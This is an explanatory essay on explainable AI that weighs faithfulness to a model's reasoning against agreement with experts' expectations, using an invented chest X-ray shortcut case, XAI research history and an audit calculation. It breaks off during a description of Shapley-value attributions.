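# Should explanations of AI decisions follow the model's reasoning or experts' expectations?

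## Two standards for a good explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops and studies methods for giving people reasons for an AI system's outputs. A loan officer may want such reasons before relying on a credit model's score, as may a radiologist before working through X-rays in the order a model has set. Researchers judge explanations by two standards. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Expectation alignment is how closely the reasons match those the audience expected. The audience is mostly domain experts, who are trained in the subject of the decision but usually not in machine learning. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other, and researchers disagree about which should take priority when that happens.

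### The marker in the corner

An invented case shows the conflict. A hospital group trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sites. One site takes the sickest patients, so pneumonia is much more common there, and its equipment prints a small marker in the corner of every image. Because the marker predicts pneumonia rather well and nothing in training restricts the model to the lungs, the model learns to flag pneumonia mainly by the marker. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it, is called a shortcut.

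Researchers have found real shortcuts like it. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) gives hospital tokens on radiographs as a typical example. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) cites work by DeGrave and colleagues in which Covid-19 models classified most images based on regions outside the lungs.

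Nobody can read a diagnostic rule off the weights of such a model, so the hospital uses a separate method to explain its outputs after the fact. This is called a post hoc explanation. Here it is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (in this case, each pixel) a share of the credit for the output. A feature attribution laid over the X-ray as colour is called a saliency map. Suppose the hospital tries two such methods on the X-ray of a patient who has pneumonia and whom the model has correctly flagged. One map highlights the marker, and the other highlights a white opacity in a lobe of the lung, which is what a radiologist would point to. Most radiologists would probably prefer the lung map, but it is false as an account of this model.

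### Three things an explanation can be about

The radiologist's preference for the lung map is understandable, since the opacity is a sign of pneumonia. An explanation can be about the model, the world, or what its reader already believes. The lung map is right about the world and fits what the radiologist believes, but it is wrong about the model.

Faithfulness concerns the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats it as a relation between an explanation and the model's behaviour on a particular input, and a radiologist's opinion of the explanation has no place in that relation. A rough check on the marker map would be to paint over the marker and see whether the prediction changes. (Several such checks exist, and they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.)

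An explanation has domain validity if the reasons it gives are correct by the accepted knowledge of the field. Painting over the marker doesn't affect this, because the opacity would be a sign of pneumonia even if no one had built the model.

Expectation alignment is how closely an explanation matches the reasons its expert readers would expect. It can be measured by asking radiologists to outline the region they would cite, then comparing the outline with the map. Experts' expectations mostly follow accepted knowledge, so alignment and domain validity tend to go together. They can differ when experts are wrong or divided, or when an explanation cites a genuine sign that the radiologists at this hospital never learned to look for. Persuasiveness is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful or matches expert reasons. A patient who doesn't know what pneumonia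 looks like on an X-ray has no expectations for the map to match, but a confidently written paragraph might still convince him.

Explanations of text models include rationales and self-explanations. A rationale is the part of an input, such as a set of words, that someone offers as the reason for an output. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. The gap between persuasiveness and faithfulness is especially easy to miss in self-explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output.

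Much of the literature uses "plausibility" for both persuasiveness and expectation alignment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and note that others call this "persuasiveness". *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) starts from that definition but separates a broad sense, in which people judge directly how reasonable an explanation seems, from a narrow sense, in which a program computes its overlap with an explanation that humans supplied beforehand. When a paper reports "plausible" explanations, a reader therefore has to check whether the procedure involved, for example, asking people if they felt convinced or counting pixels inside a radiologist's outline.

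### Four combinations

Adding a second pneumonia model to the case gives every combination of the two standards, because either map could appear beside either model's prediction. The hospital group trained the second model, which does use the opacity in the lung, on images with the corners cropped off.

| The model relies on | The map highlights | Combination | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
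|---|---|---|---|
| the marker | the marker | faithful, not aligned | The explanation method is broken, because nobody diagnoses pneumonia from the corner of an image |
| the marker | the lung | aligned, not faithful | The model examines the lung, and will work as well at a hospital that prints no marker |
| the lung | the lung | faithful and aligned | The model reads the opacity as a radiologist does, and so is right about this patient |
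| the lung | the marker | neither | The model uses a shortcut, and the hospital should withdraw it |

The radiologist sees the map but not the model's workings, so she can't tell the second and third rows apart. In the second row, her mistake can lead to overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. For example, the model might flag pneumonia in a healthy patient from the site with the marker, and she might accept the flag because the map highlights part of the lung. In the bottom row, the hospital loses a sound model.

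Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, created saliency maps for all four combinations in a task of this kind, distinguishing pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They drew the maps in Adobe Illustrator and gave each a made-up faithfulness score, either very low or very high, so that participants in their user study could tell which maps were faithful. A radiologist given only a saliency map would not have this score.

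Explanations in the faithful and aligned row can still mislead, because a saliency map shows only a location and the reader supplies the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text models with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that receives only those words. The highlighted words are a faithful explanation by the usual definition, because nothing else reached the predictor. But the selector could settle the answer itself and pass it on as a code, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other, while readers naturally assume that the predictor weighed what the words mean. To test for this, they trained a classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where guessing scores 50%, it recovered the decisions of one such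 model 69% of the time. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the code, only that nothing ruled it out.

### From rule traces to justifications

Both standards are older than neural networks. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections, reasoned with if-then rules that its builders collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it explained itself. When the program asked for a piece of information, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. In the paper's sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and typing WHY brings up rule 37. MYCIN has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,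 there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing HOW then traces any of those premises to another rule or to something the physician entered earlier. MYCIN assembled these answers from a running record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, so they were faithful to its reasoning more or less by construction.

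These explanations could still leave a physician puzzled. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug against *Pseudomonas* infections. The rule leads MYCIN to the right treatment but leaves out the reason, which is that the two drugs work better together. Their list of the purposes of explanation already contains the later dispute. Explanations should help builders find errors in the program's reasoning, so they must be faithful to that reasoning. They should also "persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate", which doesn't seem to require faithfulness.

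Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguished between describing what a program did and justifying it. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a toxic one. An earlier version produced explanations by translating its own code into English. When asked about calcium, it reported that if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to a list of reasons. This was accurate, but a physician would learn almost nothing from it. The justification is that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, and together they can cause a lethal rhythm. None of this was in the code because the program could run without it, much as, in Swartout's comparison, a cook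 can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

A programmer could type in the medical reason as stored text. Swartout objected that people can then change the code without updating the text, so the explanation no longer matches what the program does. His system, XPLAIN, avoided this by having an automatic programmer write the advisor from facts about digitalis and the heart and general principles of prescribing. It recorded each step of the derivation and drew the justifications from that record. They were medically sound if the facts were, and they were also the actual reasons the code was written as it was.

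A neural network has no such record, because nobody derived its weights from medical principles. A justification of the pneumonia flag has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a textbook or a language model, and nothing connects it to the weights. People still want justifications, though. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) separate the question "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?", much as Swartout did. In their example, a dosage recommendation comes with attribution scores such as +0.15 for kidney function, but the practitioner wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. They propose using generative AI to supply that second kind of answer alongside the first, and list keeping it faithful and domain-valid among the unsolved problems.

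### How agreement with experts became a test

Researchers could not read the models directly, so they often tested explanation methods against human judgement. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, describe this practice in work on text and images. For text, a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues counted an explanation method's high scores for words with strong sentiment as evidence in its favour. For images, researchers use a "pointing game", which checks whether the most salient region falls inside an outline of the object the model named. A systematic review by Nauta and colleagues, cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, covered papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new XAI methods. Of the 181 that ran any quantitative evaluation, 68 used agreement with human explanations, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

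The reasoning behind the test is plausible, but its first step is flawed. It assumes that an accurate model must have learned the right features. Since a correct explanation will show the features the model learned, it concludes that an explanation showing the right features is probably correct. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) looked at models that detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is visible on the X-ray, and performance fell when the researchers excluded the images with drains. High accuracy had concealed the models' reliance on the drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still warns that performance figures alone do not reveal whether a model has learned clinically relevant features.

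If a hospital applies the test to the marker model, a radiologist outlines the opacity, the lung map overlaps the outline and scores well, and the marker map scores zero. The hospital then keeps the method that produced the lung map and discards the one that found the fault. A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong about a good model or right about a bad one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Zhou and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that if a model uses a spurious correlation, a correct explanation should highlight it. They also tested the reasonable expectation that a model classifying the sentiment of sentences would ignore words like "the" and "of", and found that only 64% of such words had attributions close to zero (within 0.05 either way). Those attributions also came from a post hoc method, so some of the mismatch may be due to the method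 rather than the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out to end this confusion in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They asked researchers to state which property they were evaluating and to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also ruled out tests against human-provided correct answers, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too, and such answers bring in ideas of what the model *should* have done. In their worst case, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's reasoning.

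They did not accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

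The argument now extends to language models. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that these models write good reasons, sometimes better ones than paid crowdworkers, but argues that they deserve credit only for generating rationales, not for explaining decisions. Part of its case comes from psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made, after experimenters secretly switched the outcomes. The same doubt applies to a radiologist's account of how she reads an X-ray, so even the expert explanations used for comparison may not describe how the experts decided.

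## The arguments for each standard

Agreement with experts cannot show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. It may still be useful, for instance because people find an explanation easier to follow when it resembles their own reasoning. Some researchers still put faithfulness first, others care mainly about whether an explanation helps people understand a decision, and a third group wants both.

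### Faithfulness first

Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, advise against using plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations, to evaluate or optimise XAI methods. They accept that plausibility can help people understand an explanation, but deny that understanding depends on it. In their example, a model distinguishes bees from flies, and a heatmap highlights a flower in the picture. The heatmap is baffling on its own, but with a line of text describing the highlighted features, the reader can see that the model relies on the flower. This is easy to understand, even though nobody would give it as a reason for calling an insect a bee. Researchers who want clearer explanations could therefore develop richer forms of explanation without changing the reasons given.

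They are concerned about the model's errors, and call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. If a hospital picks the explanation method whose maps best match its radiologists' outlines, the model makes the same mistakes as before, but more of them come with a convincing map. In an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, the same group found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, so trusting the predictions with better-looking maps would not have helped a doctor avoid errors.

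They also prove that if the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who uses that plausibility to decide when to accept the model's answers cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. In a hypothetical example, a doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. She accepts 70% of its suggestions because their explanations look good, and uses her own judgement for the rest. Together they are right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of the time, and no acceptance rate would raise that above 90%. If the explanations instead lead her to accept 90% of the correct suggestions but only 40% of the wrong ones, and she is as accurate on the model's mistakes as on everything else, together they are right 93% of the time.

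The theorem is therefore an objection to plausibility that ignores correctness. Jin and colleagues would still use plausibility as an intermediate measurement, provided it rises and falls with something the user needs to detect, such as an error or a bias. They also distinguish two ways of raising it. Developers can keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its maps resemble the experts' outlines, which may teach the model better features. Or they can keep the model fixed and adjust the explanations, which Jin and colleagues criticize because it improves the pictures without improving the model.

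Others think they concede too little to plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists plausibility as a desirable property because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and argues that an explanation must be plausible for people to make sense of it. The flower example is a fair answer to this if "plausible" means that the reader would have given the same reason. It is a weaker answer if the word means only that the explanation uses ideas the reader already has, since a reader who had never seen a flower would get nothing from the text. An explanation probably does have to use terms its audience knows, but that doesn't mean it has to reach the audience's conclusions.

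A more awkward objection comes from *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which shares much of the case against plausibility. It holds that implausible explanations are the really useful ones and that nobody should use plausibility as the sole measure. But it adds that the ground truth of faithfulness is still an open question for deep neural networks, and it suggests that researchers stop claiming faithfulness until someone settles it. Putting faithfulness first would then mean prioritizing a property that nobody can fully verify. How much this matters depends on how much an imperfect method can still reveal, which can be worked out.

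### What an audit can learn from an explanation

In an example with invented figures, an auditor reviews 1,000 diagnostic models for approval, and 200 of them use a shortcut like the marker in the corner of the X-ray. She examines each model through its explanations. A faithful explanation method reveals the shortcut in 90% of the models that use one and raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound models.

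She will get 180 true alarms from the 200 shortcut models and 40 false ones from the 800 sound models. A model that sets off an alarm therefore has a 180 in 220 chance, or about 82%, of using a shortcut. The explanations of the other 780 models look ordinary, but 20 of those models, or about 2.6%, use a shortcut that the method missed. She started at 20%, so she learns a good deal from either result.

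If she instead uses a method that always produces what experts expect, the explanations of all 1,000 models look ordinary. Since 200 of the models use a shortcut, the chance that a model uses one is still 20%, and she has learned nothing from the explanations. The table adds two intermediate cases. One is a cruder method that makes more errors of both kinds. The other is a faithful method that someone has tuned towards expert opinion until it has lost half of its true alarms and half of its false ones.

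| Explanation method | Alarms among shortcut models | Alarms among sound models | Chance of a shortcut if the explanation looks ordinary | Chance of a shortcut after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 5% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Crude | 50% | 20% | 13.5% | 38% |
| Faithful, with half its alarms tuned away | 45% | 2.5% | 12.4% | 82% |
| Always what experts expect | 0% | 0% | 20% | there are no alarms |

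The crude method partly answers the worry about ground truth. Its explanations are often wrong, but they still leave the auditor better informed, because the method raises alarms more often for shortcut models than for sound ones. She needs a rough idea of how often it errs, and without any ground truth she can get that only from models whose shortcuts she already knows about. The tuned method has a less obvious fault. Its alarms are as informative as before, so anyone who checks only the alarms will think it works well. But an ordinary-looking explanation is less reassuring than before, because it now leaves about a one-in-eight chance that the model uses a shortcut.

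Jin and colleagues compare an explanation to a statistical test. A scientist runs a test to find out whether the data support a hypothesis, and nobody should design it to favour one answer. An explanation method that always matches expert opinion is like a test that gives a negative result whatever the data.

The calculation proves that such an explanation cannot be used to audit the model, but not that agreement with experts' expectations is a bad sign. With the faithful method, 760 of the 780 ordinary-looking explanations belong to sound models, and they look ordinary because those models rely on the right features. The calculation is also not an argument against training models to use those features, which would reduce the number of unsound models below 200.

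It also doesn't prove that the explanation is useless to someone judging a case. A map that always outlines the most suspicious opacity could draw a tired radiologist's attention to a shadow she had missed, and she can check the shadow on the X-ray without knowing anything about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly evaluates explanations by how much the information in them could improve a decision beyond what people manage unaided. It reanalyses two experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that they couldn't work out for themselves. An explanation could do well by this measure and still not help the auditor. The radiologist also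 runs a risk that the auditor doesn't, because the map would outline something even on a healthy patient's X-ray.

If faithfulness comes first, XAI research shouldn't treat the two standards as equal goals. Researchers would work on making explanations faithful and study whether they help people with particular tasks, but would stop developing methods meant to make a fixed model's explanations look more like an expert's.

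### Explanations that people can use

The 90% in the audit depends on the auditor recognising a shortcut when the explanation shows one. If the faithful explanation is a list of 4,000 numbers, or a scatter of highlighted words she can't interpret, she can't tell the models apart and stays at 20%. An unreadable faithful explanation is then only as useful to her as one that just matches her expectations.

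Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, describe their model for detecting fake product reviews. A standard way to explain its decisions is to highlight the words that contributed most to them. But genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words tend to reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper. People judge reviews by other cues, such as whether the writer describes an actual experience with the product or whether the story is coherent. The researchers interviewed ten people to collect these cues, wrote them into prompt templates, and had a language model explain each decision in those terms. Participants in a later experiment strongly preferred these explanations to the highlights. The design draws on the idea from sociology that an explanation is an account one person gives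 another and is good enough if it works for the purpose at hand.

They present the choice as a dilemma. An explanation can be faithful by formal tests but unintelligible to the people it is for. They call this a "transparency gloss", because it exposes the model's internals without letting anyone use them. Alternatively, people can find an explanation clear and useful without knowing how it relates to what the model did, because it was written by a language model, and language models make things up. Faithfulness depends on the causal process inside the system, while usefulness depends on the situation in which people have to judge and justify, so improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

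Their own explanations fall on the second side of the dilemma, as they openly acknowledge. They measured how people perceived the explanations but did not measure faithfulness. If the detector had learned to recognise fake reviews by their punctuation, a template built around lived experience and coherent stories could still have produced a sensible paragraph about those qualities. For an auditor, such an explanation is very close to one that always matches expectations.

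In medicine, defenders of the sense-making position have to answer critics who think that post hoc explanations don't even help people understand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) set out this criticism in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* before replying to it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that such explanations must be wrong, since a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold" because they only appear to provide understanding. In a 2018 experimental study that supports this criticism, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

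Hatherley and colleagues reply that people rely on human experts whose explanations don't reproduce the process behind their judgements either. They also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists using an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than without them. Experts with explanations were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if its input changed, which Hatherley and colleagues count as a functional understanding of the system. They also think an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision if she has an "institutional explanation" as well, a term they take from Theunissen and Browning for an account of who built the system, how, and what they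 did to avoid bias.

The comparison with human experts is the weakest of these arguments. A radiologist may well misreport how she reached a diagnosis, but her colleagues have other grounds for believing that she didn't rely on a marker in the corner of the image. They know how she trained, and they have seen her work on images from many machines. Those grounds are often missing for a new model. The institutional explanation is a sensible response to this gap, though it is evidence about the model from outside the explanation of its decision.

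The evidence of benefit is better, but it supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. An explanation that lets people predict how a model will respond to a changed input must reflect the model's behaviour to some extent. One that helps people overrule wrong predictions meets the condition in Jin and colleagues' second theorem, which concerns when a person and a model together can outperform either alone. The evidence is therefore a strong defence of explanations that are only roughly faithful, but it offers little support for a method that reproduces expert opinion whatever the model does.

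Another way to defend unfaithful explanations from language models is to treat them as arguments instead of reports of the model's reasoning. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, and suggest that decision-makers evaluate them as arguments. A language model might lay out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. She could judge the argument on its merits, as she would a colleague's, and it wouldn't matter much how the model produced it. They also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different uses. A doctor who can check every piece of evidence herself can act on a good argument from any source, but she needs the explanation to be true of the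 model if it is her reason for accepting the model's verdict.

Supporters of the sense-making view argue that research on intelligible, audience-specific explanations is worth pursuing for its own sake and needn't wait for better measures of faithfulness. Few of them would abandon faithfulness altogether. Naveed and colleagues warn against persuasive but unfounded explanations, and they propose a way to resolve the dilemma they pose.

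### Asking for both

The selector in the text models that Jacovi and Goldberg examined could mislead readers in another way besides passing its answer on as a code. In one of their invented examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative. In its training data, "Iran" was an even stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". But developers have trained the selector to imitate the words that people highlight, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful, because the predictor received nothing else. But a reader will think the model merely gave too much weight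 to "disappointed".

In this example, training for expectation alignment hid the real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but the person asking for it wants to understand the decision. When the decision is wrong, a persuasive explanation turns an honest mistake into something closer to a lie.

They propose aligned faithfulness instead. They argue that an explanation of behaviour has two parts, a causal account of what happened and the aims and reasons that observers infer from that account. Someone who sees a woman drink water, for example, supposes that she was thirsty. An explanation method is faithful if it gives accurate causal information about the decision. It is also aligned if the model behaves as readers of the explanation naturally assume.

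An explanation has aligned faithfulness if the conclusions a reader draws from it about the model are true, even if the model's reasons are terrible. A map that highlights the marker in the corner meets this standard if the radiologist correctly concludes that the model relied on the marker. It doesn't meet the standard of expectation alignment, because she would never have given that reason herself.

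To achieve this, Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of operations, in a method they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first reads the full text and decides. The selector then picks some words, and the system verifies that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. Because the decision comes first, the selector can no longer cause it, and a reader who takes the highlighted words as evidence that supports the verdict will be right. The guarantee is modest, because if "disappointed" alone is enough to produce a negative verdict, highlighting it passes the check and the reader still doesn't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many different highlights can pass, and they try to select more informative ones by asking why the model chose one answer over a particular alternative.

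Naveed and colleagues reach a different version of the third position, which they call double accountability. Participants in their experiment tended not to separate why the classifier had called a review fake from why the review was fake, and they wanted an explanation to answer both. In their view, an adequate explanation should therefore have model-fit, meaning that people can understand and check how the system decided, and world-fit, meaning that it ties the decision to evidence they can assess. The researchers recommend pairing two tests, one that stress-tests the explanation's consistency with the model and one that checks whether users can reconstruct why the evidence supports the decision, and contest the decision when the evidence doesn't support it. They also suggest a written account with selective highlighting, so that readers can check the account against the text.

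Double accountability doesn't require a single account, so it can be met even when its two demands conflict. For example, no single account of the marker model's pneumonia flag can be both true to the model and medically sound, but the hospital could report that the model relied on the marker and, separately, that the X-ray shows an opacity in one lobe. A radiologist who reads both will know that the flag is right about this patient and that the model isn't fit for use elsewhere. The problem arises when someone merges the two reports into one explanation.

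Blending the two standards into one score causes similar trouble. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats faithfulness and plausibility as independent properties and calls it desirable to satisfy both. If a researcher averaged the two, the marker map would get full marks for faithfulness and none for plausibility, and the lung map would get the reverse. Both would score 50%, even though the marker map exposes the model's fault and the lung map conceals it. Researchers who pursue both standards therefore have to report them separately.

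### When simplifying becomes deceiving

People who defend post hoc explanations and people who demand intelligible ones both assume that an explanation can leave things out, or even get them slightly wrong, without misleading anyone. Rudin's argument that such explanations must be wrong would count against all of them. The philosopher Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that they must be wrong but asks why falsehood should be a fault. Scientists routinely use idealisations, or deliberate distortions. The London Tube map similarly helps passengers by showing the tunnels as straighter than they are.

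Her two main examples show the difference between a good distortion and a bad one. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its particles didn't interact. They do, and physicists can add correction terms to account for this, but at low pressure and high temperature those terms make almost no difference. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distortion put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it.

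Sullivan takes her rule from the philosopher Michael Strevens: a simplified account may leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Particle interactions make no real difference to a thin, hot gas, and physicists use another law at high pressure, where the interactions matter. But how far nitrogen from roads travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for it.

Under the rule, a pneumonia map that shows the marker as a blurred patch and ignores thousands of pixels with tiny contributions is a fair idealisation, because changing those pixels would not change the prediction. A map that leaves out the marker and shows the lung is deceptive, even though both maps are, strictly speaking, false. The rule also explains why a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge an explanation method. Sullivan cites tests in which the best feature attribution method agreed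 with the model it explained only about 85% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the missing 15% is noise or the feature that decided the case. Other researchers have built models for which popular attribution methods failed to show the most important feature. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution methods often break the rule, as do counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would have reversed the decision.

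Explanations can deceive people even when nobody intends them to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, classifies deceptive explanations and traces many of them to technical limits, readers' biases and organisations' priorities. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that even explanations that follow accepted good practice can deceive, because people tend to overtrust systems that seem transparent. They ran a user study to demonstrate this.

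Sullivan's rule also allows expert expectations a limited role. Usually more than one simplification will keep everything that makes a difference, and Jin and colleagues themselves note that explanations can vary a good deal while remaining highly faithful. A designer can choose from these simplifications the one that a radiologist will find most familiar, without leaving out anything that makes a difference. Selecting first for faithfulness and then for agreement with experts is probably the most defensible way to pursue both standards.

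In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning post hoc explanation, which they consider paradoxical for much the same reason as Rudin. They would have domain experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and leave the study of its internals to technical specialists who don't claim to be explaining the world. Part of the paradox comes from their definitions, which count an explanation as XAI only if its faithfulness is lacking or unknown. Someone who accepts Sullivan's account of idealisation needn't accept this definition. Their practical proposal is harder to dismiss, because testing the marker model on images from a hospital that prints no marker would reveal the fault without any explanation, although the staff would still have to find the cause.

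## Deciding which standard a deployment calls for

Researchers who put faithfulness first usually have an auditor or a developer in mind. Those who put understanding first are more often thinking of a shopper, a patient or a busy doctor. Some of their disagreement is therefore about who will read the explanation, and an organisation that is buying or building an AI system can find that out for its own case. It can choose a standard by answering five questions in order:

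1. Who will read the explanation?
2. What will the reader decide with its help?
3. Does that decision depend on the model or on the world?
4. What does the law require?
5. Would it do more harm to mislead the reader or to leave her unable to understand?

The question about harm comes last because its answer depends on the reader and the decision, and because the law may already have ruled out one option.

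### The reader and the decision

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose a similar start, asking who needs the explanation, what that person needs explained, and how to deliver it. They sort readers into four groups by their goals and knowledge. Developers know the technology well but not the subject of the decision, and the reverse is true of operators, such as doctors and bankers. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, know something of both. Subjects, the patients and customers whom the decision affects, usually know little of either. Dhar and colleagues warn against relying on job titles, since one person can have several roles. A developer, for example, may act as a validator during an audit.

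The groups are a good guide to wording and detail, but they don't settle which standard should come first. In this scheme, technical faithfulness is a priority for developers, while explanations should be actionable and efficient for operators and accessible for subjects. But a refused applicant who receives an accessible, false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Although the bank should word the explanation to suit what she knows, what it must accurately describe depends on how she will use it.

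The answer to the second question therefore has to be a specific decision, not "trust" or "transparency". A radiologist might be deciding whether this patient has pneumonia, whether to read this X-ray before the others, or whether her department should keep using the model. Sometimes she doesn't need explanations of single outputs to make the decision. Dhar and colleagues mention the false positive rate as something a reader might need explained. A radiologist deciding whether to keep the model would probably learn more from its error rates at each hospital than from saliency maps of many individual X-rays.

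To help answer the third question, suppose someone replaces the model with one that gives the same output in this case for different reasons. If the reader should then decide differently, her decision depends on the model, and the explanation must be faithful to the model's reasoning. Otherwise, her decision depends on the world, and the reasons must be correct about the world. The table applies this test to six readers.

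| Reader | Decision | Should the swap change it? | What the explanation needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix in the model | Yes | Faithfulness |
| Auditor | Whether to approve the model | Yes | Faithfulness |
| Refused applicant | Whether to contest the refusal, and what to change before applying again | Yes | Faithfulness, in words she understands |
| Clinician | Whether this patient has the disease | Only if she relies on the model's verdict | Domain validity for reasons she can check, faithfulness for the rest |
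| Scientist | Which genes to test in the laboratory | No | Truth about the data, as a guide to the biology |
| Student | What to learn about the disease | No | Domain validity, at a beginner's level |

Clinicians are the difficult case. A clinician can check an opacity on an X-ray herself, but she can't use the image to confirm a prediction that a patient will die within five years, so she has to decide how far to rely on the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that a clinician who uses an explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence needs a faithful one, because an unfaithful one could lead her to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. On a single day, many clinicians both check findings themselves and decide how far to rely on the model, so a hospital may have to meet both standards and keep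 the two kinds of explanation separate.

Expectation alignment isn't the top priority for any of the six. It matters to the student and the clinician only as evidence of domain validity. If the experts share a mistake, an explanation that matches their expectations will pass it on to the student.

### True to the model or true to the data

The scientist wants to know about the data, not the model or, for the moment, what other experts think. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two popular ways of computing a feature attribution and argues that neither is better in general, because one is true to the model and the other to the data.

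Both use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Players join the group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise when he joins. That amount may depend on who is already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. In an explanation, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature joins when its value becomes known. With M features, the credit for feature i is

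φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders in which the features can join, S is the set of features that join before i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The credits add up to the output for this case minus the average output.

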